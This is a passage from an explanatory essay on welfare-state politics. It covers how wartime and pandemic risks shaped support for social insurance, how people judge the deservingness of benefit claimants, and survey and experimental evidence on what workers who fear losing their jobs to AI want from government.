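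Politicians might have changed that by drawing a lesson from the crisis. British leaders, including Labour's, mostly didn't, so Blumenau and colleagues tested arguments they had written themselves. In a 2021 survey of 2,500 adults, they showed some respondents one of four short arguments for a larger state. The argument that COVID-19 had revealed how vulnerable everyone is, and that the country needed stronger national insurance, did not change support for redistribution. But a few paragraphs in an online survey are a weak test of what years of campaigning might do. Beveridge's report sold hundreds of thousands of copies, and people argued about it for the rest of the war.

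Any shift in attitudes was brief and limited, though the effects that Rees-Jones and colleagues measured were still visible when their study ended in early 2021. *Did Covid-19 push public opinion in a more left-wing direction?* (Chakelian and Bindman, 2021) reports more sympathy for welfare in Britain's main social survey that year, but says the pollster John Curtice saw no "reset moment". People who were between 18 and 25 in 2020 are the most likely to show a lasting effect, but it is too early to know whether they do.

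### Why some schemes outlasted the danger

Wartime states can shrink quickly. In 1943 the historian R. H. Tawney described how Britain built an enormous system of economic controls during the First World War without debating whether it was a good idea. Ministers added each piece to deal with an emergency. Few people had changed their minds about what the state should do, the war was too short to change their habits, and afterwards the interests that had always opposed controls got rid of them. But in the Second World War, the public debated a permanent scheme while the danger still existed. Parliament then passed the main laws between 1945 and 1948, before peacetime differences in risk had become what voters noticed most.

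The pandemic gave governments much less time to act on a sense of shared risk. In the British panel, people's perceived risk of unemployment jumped in April 2020 but was back to its old level by June. Many office workers had found that they could work from home, and some were saving money. By summer, people could see who was safe and who was exposed to a danger that had seemed shared in spring.

Most pandemic programmes also had an end date. Britain closed the furlough scheme in September 2021. The larger child benefits that the United States paid to most families with children in 2021 lapsed at the end of the year because Congress did not renew them. Medicaid enrolment grew from 65 million to 87 million while the government suspended eligibility checks, but, according to *Safety net program participation and churning during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the federal government has since prioritised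 cutting spending. Interest in a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, also revived. Weisstanner (2022), in *COVID-19 and welfare state support*, found that this interest led to little change in policy, partly because public opinion gave politicians few reasons to act.

An end date forces a new vote once people know how they came through the crisis, and the laboratory participants who knew they would be paying wanted much lower taxes. Britain's post-war insurance had no end date. To abolish it, opponents would have needed a majority that included middle-class families who were already paying contributions and expecting pensions. Schemes survived where governments passed permanent laws while people were still uncertain how they would fare, and where the better-off had something to lose by leaving. Where either condition was missing, a common danger usually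 produced emergency spending and a brief change in opinion. This is a reasonable reading of the history, but it rests on a handful of countries and crises and has not been tested as a general rule.

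## When do people help those whose risks they do not share?

When 900 of 1,000 workers know that their own jobs are safe, they have no insurance motive to pay for the other 100. But if 50 of those 100 lose their jobs, a benefit of $20,000 each costs every person still in work only about $1,050 a year, and many people with safe jobs vote for policies that cost them that much. Their support depends heavily on what they think of the people who would get the money.

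### The quick judgement

In 1995 a Dutch survey asked how far 29 groups had a right to financial support from society, and the sociologist Wim van Oorschot used the answers to study how people decide who deserves help. *Welfare State Deservingness in the Era of Mass Higher Education* (Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the five cues that researchers now use, known as CARIN. People look more kindly on claimants who had little control over what happened to them (control), seem grateful and willing to follow the rules (attitude), have paid in or will do so later (reciprocity), belong to the same group as the person judging (identity) and are in serious need (need). A 55-year-old neighbour who paid contributions for 30 years, lost her job when the factory closed and now applies for every vacancy does well on all five, while a 25-year-old who walked out of his first job and shows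 no interest in another does badly on at least three.

Van Oorschot's 2006 comparison of European countries found that the public rated old people as the most deserving, followed by sick and disabled people, the unemployed and then immigrants. Deservingness cues explain this order fairly well, since nobody chooses to be old and most pensioners have worked. But the insurance motive could explain it too. Nearly every voter expects to be old, many fear illness, fewer fear unemployment, and hardly any expect to become immigrants. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to vary what voters know about a claimant while holding the voters' own risk constant.

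Michael Bang Petersen argues that people respond to cues about welfare claimants with a heuristic, rather than weighing each cue separately. This mental shortcut replaces a hard question (is this a good policy?) with an easy one (is this person lazy or unlucky?). A cue, such as a report that a claimant turned down a job, leads people to classify the claimant as one or the other. They feel compassion for unlucky claimants and anger at lazy ones, and the feeling then shapes their opinion of the benefit itself. *Deservingness versus values in public opinion on welfare* (Petersen et al., 2010) argues that cues in public debate or the media trigger the heuristic automatically, which leaves less room for people's political values.

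*Social Welfare as Small-Scale Help* (Petersen, 2012) tested whether people sort welfare claimants into the lazy and the unlucky. Respondents saw several claimants, each with a description, and then tried to recall which description belonged to whom. People who sort claimants this way will often mix up two unlucky claimants but seldom confuse an unlucky one with a lazy one. Petersen ran the test in national surveys in different countries and found this kind of sorting despite differences in culture and political outlook.

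Petersen thinks people apply the deservingness heuristic quickly because it dates from life in small groups of hunter-gatherers. Sharing food with someone who had had a bad week made sense in those groups because that person would later return the favour, while feeding someone who never tried was a loss. In this account, modern voters judge a national benefit as if a neighbour had asked them for help. The heuristic is related to the insurance motive, since both favour sharing with people who would contribute if their luck were better, but it depends on the claimant's willingness to contribute instead of the voter's own risk.

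Other researchers have looked for the source of these judgements in particular societies. According to *Who Deserves Help* (Petersen, 2012), the political scientist Martin Gilens linked them to American individualism, and Bo Rothstein linked them to the design of welfare institutions. Rothstein's idea is that schemes for the poor alone, unlike schemes that cover everybody, invite other people to ask whether the poor deserve the money. People in different countries sort claimants in the same way, which counts against a purely American explanation. This is weaker evidence for an evolved instinct, because any society that funds benefits from taxes has good reason to teach its members to dislike free-riders.

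### Why Danes and Americans can agree

Danes pay for one of the world's most generous welfare states, and Americans are much more likely than Danes to associate welfare with laziness. In *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare* (2014), Lene Aarøe and Petersen tested whether this difference would disappear if both groups had the same information. They asked people in both countries about a man on welfare and randomly varied his description. Some respondents learned nothing useful about him. Others learned that he had always worked, had been injured at work and was keen to return. The rest learned that he had no motivation to find a job.

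When given no information about a claimant, Americans were keener than Danes to tighten the rules on who can claim. This difference disappeared when they read a description of either an injured man or an unmotivated one. Both groups were largely willing to help the injured man and reacted strongly against the unmotivated one. Danes and Americans seem to apply the same test, but they assume different things about a claimant they know nothing about.

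The two descriptions are extreme, and they change several cues at once (injury, work record and motivation), so the experiment can't show which cue mattered most. Most real claimants fall somewhere between the two men, which gives politicians and newspapers considerable choice over which examples to use. In 2011 and 2012, Danes argued about "Poor Carina", a single mother whom a politician had presented as poor but many people thought was comfortably off, and "Lazy Robert", who openly preferred welfare to low-paid work. Hedegaard (2014) found that about four in ten Danes changed their opinion of social assistance after the two cases, mostly towards less support. Aarhus University quotes Aarøe as saying that calling people on welfare "lazy" or "unlucky" can easily have a big effect on public attitudes.

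Sick people need no favourable description to be seen as deserving help. Jensen and Petersen (2017), in *The Deservingness Heuristic and the Politics of Health Care*, found that people tend to class the sick as deserving before they have consciously thought about it, and that this bias outweighs other influences on opinion. This bias produces broad support for public health care, while unemployment benefits divide voters. Jensen and Petersen suggest that it evolved because, for most of human history, injuries and infections struck largely by chance, whereas going without food could be a sign of idleness.

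People's unconscious sympathy for the sick may not match how much control patients had over their illness, since much modern illness has to do with smoking, diet and drink. This sympathy would explain why participants in the healthcare experiments of *The politics of pooling risk* were ready to subsidise vulnerable people. Workers who lose their jobs do not get the same unconscious sympathy, so their support depends on why other people think they lost them.

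### Luck, effort and what counts as fair

Aarøe and Petersen measured opinions about a described man. Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (2020), had people decide what real workers would be paid. They recruited 1,334 workers online to do short tasks and paired them, initially giving one worker in each pair $6 and the other nothing. They then had 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Norwegians, broadly representative of their countries, each decide whether to move money between the workers in one pair. These spectators had no money of their own at stake, so the insurance motive could not affect their choices.

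In some pairs a lottery picked the winner, and in others the more productive worker won. In a third version a lottery picked the winner, but giving the loser one dollar took two from the winner. All spectators knew which rule applied.

On average across the three versions, Americans left a gap between the two workers equal to 43 per cent of the pair's total pay, and Norwegians left a gap of 24 per cent. Among Americans, 42.3 per cent divided the money equally and 32.4 per cent moved none of it. Among Norwegians, 63.3 per cent divided it equally and 14.8 per cent moved none. In both countries, people accepted far more inequality when it came from productivity instead of luck, and the cost of redistribution had almost no effect on how much they accepted.

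Almås and colleagues then estimated how many people hold each of three views of fairness. Egalitarians divide the money equally even when one worker did better. Libertarians leave the winner everything even when a lottery decided. Meritocrats equalise after a lottery but reward the better worker. Each spectator saw only one version, so the researchers could not identify individual meritocrats. Instead, they subtracted the share of people who favoured the lottery winner from the share who favoured the more productive worker, because the first group should contain only libertarians and the second both libertarians and meritocrats. By this estimate, 37.5 per cent of Americans and 42.5 per cent of Norwegians are meritocrats. The countries differ because the United States has more libertarians and Norway has more egalitarians.

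This appears to conflict with Aarøe and Petersen, who found that giving Danes and Americans the same information brought their views together. The results probably differ because the information was about different kinds of claim. An injured man who wants to work has an obvious need, and people in both countries think someone should meet it. A worker who lost a lottery over $6 has only a claim to equal treatment, which many Americans don't recognise. So people given the same information can agree that a person should get help and still disagree about how equal incomes should be. A worker replaced by a machine might therefore get sympathy as a person in need but little support for a claim to an equal share of the gains.

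### Race, and two kinds of fairness

People who know nothing about individual claimants judge them by their beliefs about the group. In *Why Americans Hate Welfare* (1999), Gilens argued that white Americans support spending on education, health and the elderly but oppose welfare, largely because they believe that black people are lazy and that most welfare recipients are black. In 1996 he found that black people made up 62 per cent of the poor people pictured in the main American news magazines, but 29 per cent of the actual poor. Here a stereotype about claimants' identity shapes judgments about control, meaning whether claimants are to blame for their need.

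Unlike Alt and Iversen's account of perceived risk, Gilens's argument addresses why white Americans object so much more to welfare than to other spending on people in need.

Even people without prejudice can want to tax the rich and also cut benefits. In *Fair Enough?* (2023), Charlotte Cavaillé argues that people apply different ideas of fairness to taking from the rich and giving to the poor. They judge high incomes by proportionality, meaning whether the reward matches talent and effort. They judge benefits by reciprocity, meaning whether recipients do their part or take advantage of those who do. A bus driver might think that bankers earn far more than they deserve and that half the claimants on the estate are cheating. The driver could reasonably answer either yes or no when asked whether the government should reduce income differences.

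Much of the research on job risk relies on surveys that ask only that question, which mixes two opinions that can change independently. Cavaillé's distinction also suggests that anger at people who grow rich from a new technology could lead to higher taxes on them but not to generous payments for the people it displaces. The revenue could go to hospitals, pensions or lower taxes for people in work.

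### People who are already safe

The views of the affluent have a disproportionate influence on policy, at least in the United States. Gilens and Page found that policy there follows the wishes of business groups and the richest tenth much more closely than those of the average citizen. Evidence from other countries is mixed.

Cohn, Jessen and colleagues (2019), in *Why do the rich oppose redistribution?*, compared 465 Americans in the top 5 per cent, by income or financial assets, with 417 from the rest of the population. Both groups made choices about pairs of workers, similar to the choices in the study of Americans and Norwegians. The rich accepted more inequality than the others, and the difference was greatest when luck alone had decided who won. When performance decided, neither group redistributed much.

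The obvious explanations did not fit the evidence well. Rich respondents were no more likely than others to believe that hard work brings success, had no less faith in government, and gave a larger share of their income to charity. Their choices did depend on how they had become rich. People from wealthy families chose much as the average American did, while those who had climbed to the top accepted more inequality. Perhaps people who took risks and won come to feel that it is fair for winners to keep what they get, or perhaps people who already thought this were more likely to start businesses. When Cohn and colleagues accounted for these choices, the gap between the rich and everyone else in views on taxes and voting shrank by up to 45 per cent.

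Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2015) had reached a harsher conclusion about a younger elite, students at Yale Law School. Participants divided money between themselves and a stranger, and each dollar they gave up might bring the other person more or less than a dollar. The law students put more weight on their own payoff than ordinary Americans did, and more on the total than on equality. But Nax and colleagues (2021), in *Are elites really less fair-minded?*, note that the students had played interactive versions of the game while the general population had played a standard one. When both groups played the standard game in a replication, they did not differ significantly, and any tendency was the opposite of what Fisman's team had reported.

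*Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (Preuss, Reyes and colleagues, 2025) avoids that problem by using the spectator design, so its results can be compared with those from four representative American samples. Its 271 spectators, all MBA students at Cornell University, decided in class how much to pay pairs of workers. The table converts the results into the average pay gap that people left between a winner and a loser when the pair's total pay was $6.

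| Who decided | Winner chosen by luck | Winner chosen by performance |
|---|---|---|
| Americans in general | $1.74 | $3.42 |
| MBA students | $2.58 | $3.66 |

The MBA students differed most from other Americans when luck decided who won, as Cohn's rich respondents did. If only half of each dollar taken from a lucky winner reached the loser, the students left a pay gap that was larger by about a fifth of total pay, whereas representative samples have barely reacted to such losses. The evidence is limited because the students are not yet an elite, and 67 of the 338 who opened the experiment quit before making any choice.

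The studies suggest that many successful people see nothing unfair in a large reward for good luck. Such people would feel little duty to share a windfall from AI, even though the studies give little support to the idea that rich people are simply selfish. Charity may not replace redistribution, since donors choose whom they help and can stop at any time.

Affluent people can also support redistribution out of self-interest, because they fear crime. Rueda and Stegmueller found this fear among the rich in unequal regions of Western Europe. Regional inequality had a large effect on how much redistribution the rich wanted but very little effect on the poor.

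The evidence compares people in different regions at the same time, so it can't rule out that unequal regions, which often contain large cities, have other features that make the rich both more fearful and more left-wing. Fear of crime also doesn't reliably lead the rich to support redistribution. They can instead vote for more police, hire guards or move to a gated estate, and each of these may look like better value than a national benefit. Transfers appeal to them most where they share streets, trains and schools with everyone else.

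### How people judge a worker replaced by a machine

People who lose their jobs to machines did not choose to, so the heuristic should class them as unlucky. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020) provide an early test in *Labor Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*. They showed Americans a newspaper-style report of a plant closure, keeping the consequences for workers the same and varying only the cause: new technology, a fall in demand, bad management, or one of three kinds of outsourcing abroad.

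All the closures made people want the government to act, mainly by restricting trade. Even the technology version raised demand for trade protection, although tariffs don't stop machines from replacing workers. Demand for financial help rose clearly only when bad management caused the closure. People may have been most willing to compensate workers in that case because the closure was clearly management's fault. They may regard new technology as progress and so blame no one for the closures it causes.

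*Automation versus openness* reports a similar pattern from a survey of 3,100 working-age people in Spain in late 2018. The survey described a company that dismisses nearly all its workers and moves production to a new plant in Spain, Portugal or China, which uses either new workers or robots. Across all versions, about 57 per cent of respondents wanted the government to compensate the dismissed workers, and about 79 per cent wanted it to offer training. Neither figure depended on whether robots were involved. Hiring foreign workers changed one answer. When the company hired in another part of Spain, 48 per cent wanted the government to prevent the move, compared with 55 per cent when it hired in Portugal and 57 per cent when it hired in China. Robots had no consistent effect of this kind.

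A second experiment in the same survey tested who respondents thought deserved help. They saw profiles of two unemployed people and chose which should have priority for a guaranteed monthly income with no time limit. The profiles varied at random in age, sex, education, former pay and the reason for losing the job. People who had lost their jobs to robots or software were about 20 percentage points more likely to be chosen than people who had lost them through low productivity. But they were no more likely to be chosen than people who had lost their jobs because of offshoring, foreign competition or incompetent managers. People who had lost their jobs through illness were chosen most often.

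An American experiment links these judgements to blame. In *Public support for assistance for workers displaced by technology*, Werfel, Witko and Heinrich (2022) told respondents that a worker had lost a job to technology, to a foreign worker or to another American. Respondents blamed the worker most when the job went to another American, and the less they blamed the worker, the more they supported unemployment benefits. When an employer chooses one American over another, people suspect that something was wrong with the one who lost the job, which they don't suspect when the job goes to a machine or a factory abroad.

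The public treats technology as one of several ways people lose jobs through no fault of their own. Job losses from technology also seem to arouse less anger than those from trade. McGill University's *Only some kinds of job losses cause voters to elect strong leaders* (2026) describes research in which Americans turned towards authoritarian leaders more when firms moved jobs abroad than when firms automated them. Less anger may mean less scapegoating, but it also puts less pressure on governments to help the workers.

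These experiments mostly concerned robots and factory closures, and people may react differently to AI. The Spanish researchers thought people react mildly to automation partly because no obvious group of outsiders gains from it. AI has conspicuous winners, including a few very valuable companies and their owners. If people come to see a layoff as a transfer to those companies, they may react more as they do to offshoring, by demanding that it stop, or as they do to bad management, by demanding compensation for the workers.

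AI may also displace different kinds of workers than earlier technologies did. Diessner and colleagues asked Americans to choose which of two recently laid-off workers should get more government income support. All the workers had earned about $60,000, so respondents could not take a degree as a sign of higher past pay. Having a college degree lowered a worker's chance of selection by 10 percentage points, and the effect was more than twice as large among respondents who strongly believed that graduates easily find new jobs. Reading that computers and smartphones had mainly benefited graduates lowered a graduate's chance by a further 2.6 points. Even respondents with degrees favoured the worker without one.

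People are less willing to help laid-off graduates because they believe graduates need less help, and AI could make that belief false. Graduates already made up nearly 37 per cent of unemployed Americans at the start of 2026. If AI takes over tasks in law, accounting or programming, a laid-off graduate may have as much trouble finding work as anyone else, and Diessner and colleagues think the public could become more willing to help. But beliefs about who benefits from technology change slowly, so the public may still think the first graduates displaced by AI will be fine.

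### If the work never comes back

In all these experiments, someone had recently lost a job in an economy where most people still worked. Nobody has tested how voters would judge people who can never find work because machines do it more cheaply. The five cues still suggest where opinion might change. The table compares a worker whom AI has just displaced with a younger person who has never found a job.

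| Cue | Displaced last year | Never employed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The employer bought software | Few jobs exist, but some classmates found one |
| Attitude | Sends off applications every week | Has stopped applying, since nobody replies |
| Reciprocity | Paid taxes for 20 years | Has never paid income tax |
| Identity | A former colleague | A stranger, if safe and jobless people live apart |
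| Need | A sudden and visible loss | Lasting, but a regular benefit may hide it |

The displaced worker makes the better impression on every line. This matters if Petersen is right that people feel compassion for those who would return the favour, because they may then struggle to feel it for a whole class of people who never get the chance. The same person could move towards the other column without doing anything wrong, because people give less weight to 20 years of past contributions as the years out of work add up.

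Training, the most popular form of help in the Spanish survey, illustrates the problem. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports a 2026 poll of working-class American voters in which 84 per cent supported free training for workers displaced by AI, while 69 per cent supported an unemployment fund paid for by taxing the companies that replace them. Training may be popular partly because people who train show they are trying. If there are no jobs at the end of the course, training no longer leads back to work and serves only to make claimants look deserving.

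People might also become kinder to the unemployed if AI replaced many workers. The public already supports large groups who do no paid work, and it considers pensioners and disabled people more deserving than the unemployed. Pensioners have contributed and children will, but some disabled people never have and never will, and voters still think they deserve help. They keep that support because everyone accepts that they had no choice, often because a doctor has certified it. If nearly everyone in a town lost their work to AI, the cause would be just as clear, and people would no longer see joblessness as a sign of someone's character.

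People may therefore judge the jobless most harshly when joblessness is common but far from universal. If one worker in five were permanently out of work, every voter would know someone with similar skills who had found a job, and would see that as proof that the others could too. The studies of the affluent found that successful people tend to accept rewards that come from luck, so those who kept their jobs by chance might well feel that they had earned them.

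A favourable judgement of claimants does not determine how much people will pay to support them. Spectators in the pay experiments divided other people's money, and survey respondents who chose between two claimants paid nothing. In the example of 1,000 workers, supporting 50 people cost each person in work about $1,050 a year. If 300 lost their jobs for good, the same $20,000 benefit would cost each of the remaining 700 about $8,600, or more than a fifth of a $40,000 wage. If AI had tripled that wage, the cost would be 7 per cent of it.

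## What do people who expect AI to affect their jobs want from the state?

Workers who fear they will be among the 300 have much more reason to want the $20,000 benefit than the 700 who would pay for it. In the simple insurance model, a worker who thinks AI has raised their risk from 5 to 10 per cent should want a tax twice as high. Surveys of tens of thousands of people about AI, jobs and policy only partly support this prediction.

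### What researchers knew before ChatGPT

Older research on robots and software mostly supported the prediction. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, describe the usual reasoning in this research as being that new technology makes workers feel less secure, and workers who feel less secure want more protection. In 2019 Thewissen and Rueda linked the risk of automation to support for redistribution. Most later studies of redistribution and unemployment benefits found the same link, whether they measured risk by how routine a job's tasks were or by asking workers how worried they felt. Few found that workers at risk wanted more training.

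Experiments gave weaker results. Golin and Rauh (2022) raised support for redistribution by giving people information about the potential for automation, though this did little to change plans to retrain, according to *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025). But Haslberger and colleagues describe two projects that found no such effect. In Spain, Gallego and colleagues (2022) found that information about technological risk increased support for slowing technology down, but not for compensating workers. In a series of studies by Zhang (2022), information about automation changed people's beliefs about the risk but not the policies they wanted.

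Small experiments could easily miss the effect. Suppose the information raises people's estimates of their own risk by three percentage points. In Rehm's American data, each point of risk went with about three quarters of a point more support for redistribution, so support should rise by a little over two points. An experiment would need nearly 8,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that.

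### What people want when they fear losing a job to AI

In 2024 the OECD asked more than 27,000 people in 27 countries how likely it was that an AI tool such as ChatGPT would take over their job, or their job opportunities, within five years. About 35 per cent thought it likely or very likely. This share was about the same at every level of education, although earlier waves of automation mainly threatened people with less schooling. The share was above 50 per cent in Turkey and South Korea and about 20 per cent in Estonia and Austria.

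The OECD also asked about four policies for dealing with technological change, including a robot tax, which firms would pay when they replace workers with machines. The table shows approximate support among people who differ in their fear of AI but are alike in education, income, age, sex and type of contract.

| Policy | Fear losing their job to AI | Do not fear it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | 60% | 47% |
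| Universal basic income | 55% | 50% |
| More generous unemployment benefits | just under 50% | slightly lower |
| More adult training | 53% | over 60% |

Fear therefore made almost no difference to support for unemployment benefits, the policy that most resembles insurance against losing a job. This may not count against the insurance motive, because unemployment benefits are poor insurance against losing a job for good. A 45-year-old who earns $40,000 a year would earn $800,000 by the age of 65. If AI ends that career, a benefit that pays half the old wage for a year replaces $20,000 of those earnings. A basic income would last for life, and a robot tax might save the job, so someone who wants protection from a permanent loss could reasonably prefer either to unemployment benefits.

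A robot tax, though, tries to prevent job losses, as Friedman and Iversen expected very unequal societies to do, and it redistributes only if the state pays out the revenue. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, also found support for prevention. The researchers grouped respondents by their beliefs about who wins and loses from AI. One large group thought that AI harms consumers and replaces workers instead of complementing their skills, and these beliefs were associated with support for policies that delay job losses.

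Training is popular with people who think they will not need it. People whose jobs are at risk may doubt that a course will lead to a job, or may need money sooner than a course could help them. Politicians who follow majority opinion may therefore offer displaced workers a policy that those workers value less than other people do.

Differences between countries offer some evidence for the insurance motive. Where governments already spent more on social protection, people who feared AI were less likely to want bigger unemployment benefits or a basic income, as one would expect if they already had good cover. Their support for robot taxes was the same everywhere, which also fits, since generous benefits don't protect anyone's job.

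People who thought that many claimants do not deserve their benefits supported robot taxes and training more than others did, and basic income and unemployment benefits less. Richer people preferred training to cash, but income had no clear relationship with support for robot taxes. A coalition for keeping people in work could therefore include voters who dislike paying benefits to people who are out of work.

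For unemployment benefits, people's general outlook mattered much more than their fear of AI. People who thought the government should do more for economic security had about two and a half times the odds of wanting larger benefits. The data come from a single survey, so they cannot show whether fear of AI changed anyone's views or whether people who already distrusted business were quicker to fear AI. Haslberger and colleagues also suspect that the OECD's questionnaire, which covers only risks, made people report more worry than they usually feel.

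### Exposure, expected gain and expected loss

Workers who are highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI can do or help with many of their tasks, do not necessarily fear it. A translator and a software architect may both be highly exposed, but the translator may expect to lose clients while the architect expects to finish twice as many projects. Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that highly exposed workers tend to expect AI to make them more productive and so improve their pay and job prospects.

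Lall combined existing data from Western Europe with new experiments. Workers in occupations more exposed to AI supported redistribution less. They were also more likely to support the mainstream right, and less likely to support the left or the populist right, which increasingly favours welfare spending. Earlier research on automation, by contrast, had found that people in exposed jobs wanted more redistribution.

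Alt and Iversen's formula for the preferred tax includes both income and risk, and it shows when Lall's result is consistent with the insurance motive. The table is for a worker with an average income and a 5 per cent risk of losing it, in a welfare state that pays most benefits to people out of work (*k* is 0.2, as in the earlier example).

| What the worker expects from AI | Income, as a multiple of the average | Risk | Preferred tax |
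|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 1.0 | 5% | 6.3% |
| Higher pay, same risk | 1.5 | 5% | 5.8% |
| Higher pay, higher risk | 1.5 | 8% | 9.2% |
| Same pay, higher risk | 1.0 | 8% | 10.0% |

A worker who expects AI to raise their pay without adding to their risk wants slightly less redistribution, as Lall found. But risk matters far more than pay in this formula. A rise in risk of just half a percentage point more than cancels the effect of a 50 per cent pay rise. Pay counts for more where the state spends more on people in work. With *k* at 0.6, risk has to rise by 2.5 points to cancel the same pay rise. So exposed workers who are thinking about insurance will want less redistribution only if they expect AI to add very little to their risk. Because Lall's argument includes this condition, the finding refines the insurance motive instead of contradicting it. Opinion could reverse quickly if layoffs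 reached these occupations.

Some of the pattern may also predate AI. The most exposed occupations include many well-paid professions, whose members had less to gain from redistribution long before ChatGPT. Comparing occupations cannot fully separate people's expectations about AI from everything else about their work, so Lall's experiments are useful.

Workers could also be overestimating their gains from AI. Brüll and colleagues surveyed German tax advisers, who run their own firms, and told some of them how much of their staff's work software could already do. For bookkeeping and payroll clerks, the official estimate was 100 per cent of core tasks. The advisers who learned this expected higher revenue and profits but hardly any growth in wages. If the same is true of other employers, many workers who expect better pay from AI will not get it, and will no longer have that reason to want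 less redistribution.

AI's effect on votes is a poor guide to its effect on opinion about redistribution. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) found that AI adoption raised the Democratic vote share in the 2020 and 2024 American presidential elections, partly because voters responded to better local economic conditions. So economic gains from AI may help the left in one place while exposure to AI helps the mainstream right in another, and both can happen without anyone changing their views on taxes.

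To test the insurance motive directly, researchers can ask people whether they personally expect to win or lose from AI. Green, Grant and colleagues (2025) did this in *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations*, using a representative survey in Great Britain. Among workers, 24 per cent expected AI to harm their prospects and 10 per cent expected to benefit. These expectations were related to experts' ratings of how exposed each occupation is, but also to education, sex, age and sector of employment, so an occupational score alone would misclassify many people.

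People who expected to win from AI and people who expected to lose supported redistribution to a similar degree, but they differed on immigration and on investment in education and training. This contradicts the simple insurance motive, which implies that expected losers should want clearly more redistribution than expected winners. Perhaps the expected winners want it for other people's sake. The difference may also be too small for a survey to find. Out of 1,000 workers, about 100 would expect to win and 240 to lose, and the gap between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. That is enough to hide a gap of nine points, the size Rehm found between Americans in the safest and some of the riskiest occupations.

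### People who had just used ChatGPT

Haslberger and colleagues thought that reading about automation might be too abstract to change anyone's mind, so they had people use the technology. In July 2023 the polling company YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age Britons who had ChatGPT accounts. Of these, 30 per cent used it at least once a week and 23 per cent had never used it. They all did three office-style tasks. They improved an email about a dispute at work, judged which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and asked the other 537 not to. The best tenth in each group earned a bonus.

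Using ChatGPT made people five to eight percentage points more likely to think AI would benefit them and do more good than harm, and seven to ten points less likely to call it a serious threat or to want the government to limit it. On average, it did not make them more afraid of losing their jobs to machines or to someone better with technology. Yet their support for government training clearly rose. Their support for unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs also rose, but by amounts that could be due to chance. They also placed themselves further to the left.

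The researchers call this a sociotropic response, meaning one driven by concern for how society as a whole is doing. On their account, people found the tool useful and expected to do well themselves, but realised that others might not. This would explain why the British winners and losers had similar views on redistribution, and it fits the finding that people sympathise with workers who lose their jobs through no fault of their own.

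The results for separate groups fit the insurance motive better than the averages do. The table shows how many people thought they were likely to lose their job to someone with better technological skills, and how support for unemployment benefits changed.

| Group | Expected to lose job, without ChatGPT | Expected to lose job, with ChatGPT | Support for unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 13% | 7% | fell |
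| Men | 8% | 10% | rose |
| Graduates | 11% | 8% | no clear change |
| Non-graduates | 6% | 14% | rose to the graduates' level |

Support for benefits rose among men and non-graduates, whose fear also rose, and fell among women, whose fear fell. The older research would predict this pattern, but it did not show up in the average because the changes cancelled out. The groups are small, so some of these shifts may be chance, and fear of losing a job directly to technology did not change in any group. Women also moved to the left as much as men did, which fear cannot explain. Still, this experiment is not good evidence that insurance has stopped mattering. Both motives could have been at work in different people.

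Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2025) claim less in the published version of their paper than they did in the draft. They conclude that using AI strengthens support for activating policies, which help people back into work, and no longer stress a general move towards redistribution. This is consistent with the OECD's data, in which training was the only policy with more support among people who felt safe than among people who feared AI.

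The experiment took place when ChatGPT was eight months old, and few people had reason to fear for their career because of a tool that could improve an email. In the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), the researchers warn that perceived risk may rise as firms use AI more and the winners and losers become clearer. Haslberger, in *How do people reason about social protection in the age of AI?*, plans a larger experiment with 3,000 people each in the United States and Germany. Some participants will do a task and then watch AI perform as a helpful colleague or as a competitor, and some will hear optimistic or pessimistic predictions from experts.

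### How many Americans expect to lose

American pollsters asked about AI and work repeatedly during 2026. Ipsos's *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026) covered 1,533 people who were working or looking for work. Groundwork Collaborative, which Semafor describes as a liberal group, paid for the poll. Only 6 per cent of those in work thought AI would replace their own job. Another 34 per cent thought it would improve their job, 24 per cent thought it would make the job harder or less satisfying, and 34 per cent expected no effect.

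Expectations differed by income and education. In Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), four in ten workers who earned more than $100,000 expected AI to improve their job. So did 46 per cent of graduates, compared with 19 per cent of people with a high school education. Ten per cent of workers who earned less than $50,000 expected AI to replace them, compared with 5 per cent of high earners. Fortune (2026) reports a similar divide in a poll by the Milken Institute think tank and the polling firm Harris, in which 68 per cent of business leaders and 27 per cent of workers expected to be better off in five years.

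If these expectations are right, most people who lose their jobs to AI will already be badly paid. Rehm and colleagues found that support for the unemployed was weaker where low pay and insecurity went together. But the Ipsos questions on AI do not cover taxes or benefits, so the poll cannot show whether optimistic high earners want less redistribution, as Lall's European professionals do.

High and low earners did agree about workers in general, with two thirds of respondents at every level of income and education expecting AI to make working life worse. Ipsos offered only two answers: AI would free up time from repetitive tasks and help workers with harder ones, or it would eliminate jobs and increase the pressure on workers. Respondents who expected both had to choose one, and nobody could answer that little would change. Still, only 6 per cent expected to lose their own job, so most worried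 Americans are worried about other people.

How many people seem to be at risk depends heavily on the question.

| Who asked | Whom | What they expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Americans in work | AI will replace my job | 6% |
| Green and colleagues | British workers | I will lose out from AI at work | 24% |
| OECD | People in 27 countries | AI is likely to take over my job, or job opportunities, within five years | 35% |
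| Reuters and Ipsos | Americans | AI could put me or someone in my household out of work | 53% |

The last figure comes from Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), which reports that people of different ages, sexes and levels of education were about equally worried. "Could" is much weaker than "will", and a household may contain several workers. The surveys also differ in country and date, but Americans answered the questions that produced 6 and 53 per cent in the same month. The weaker wording may be more relevant to the insurance motive, since people insure against things that could happen even if they don't expect them to.

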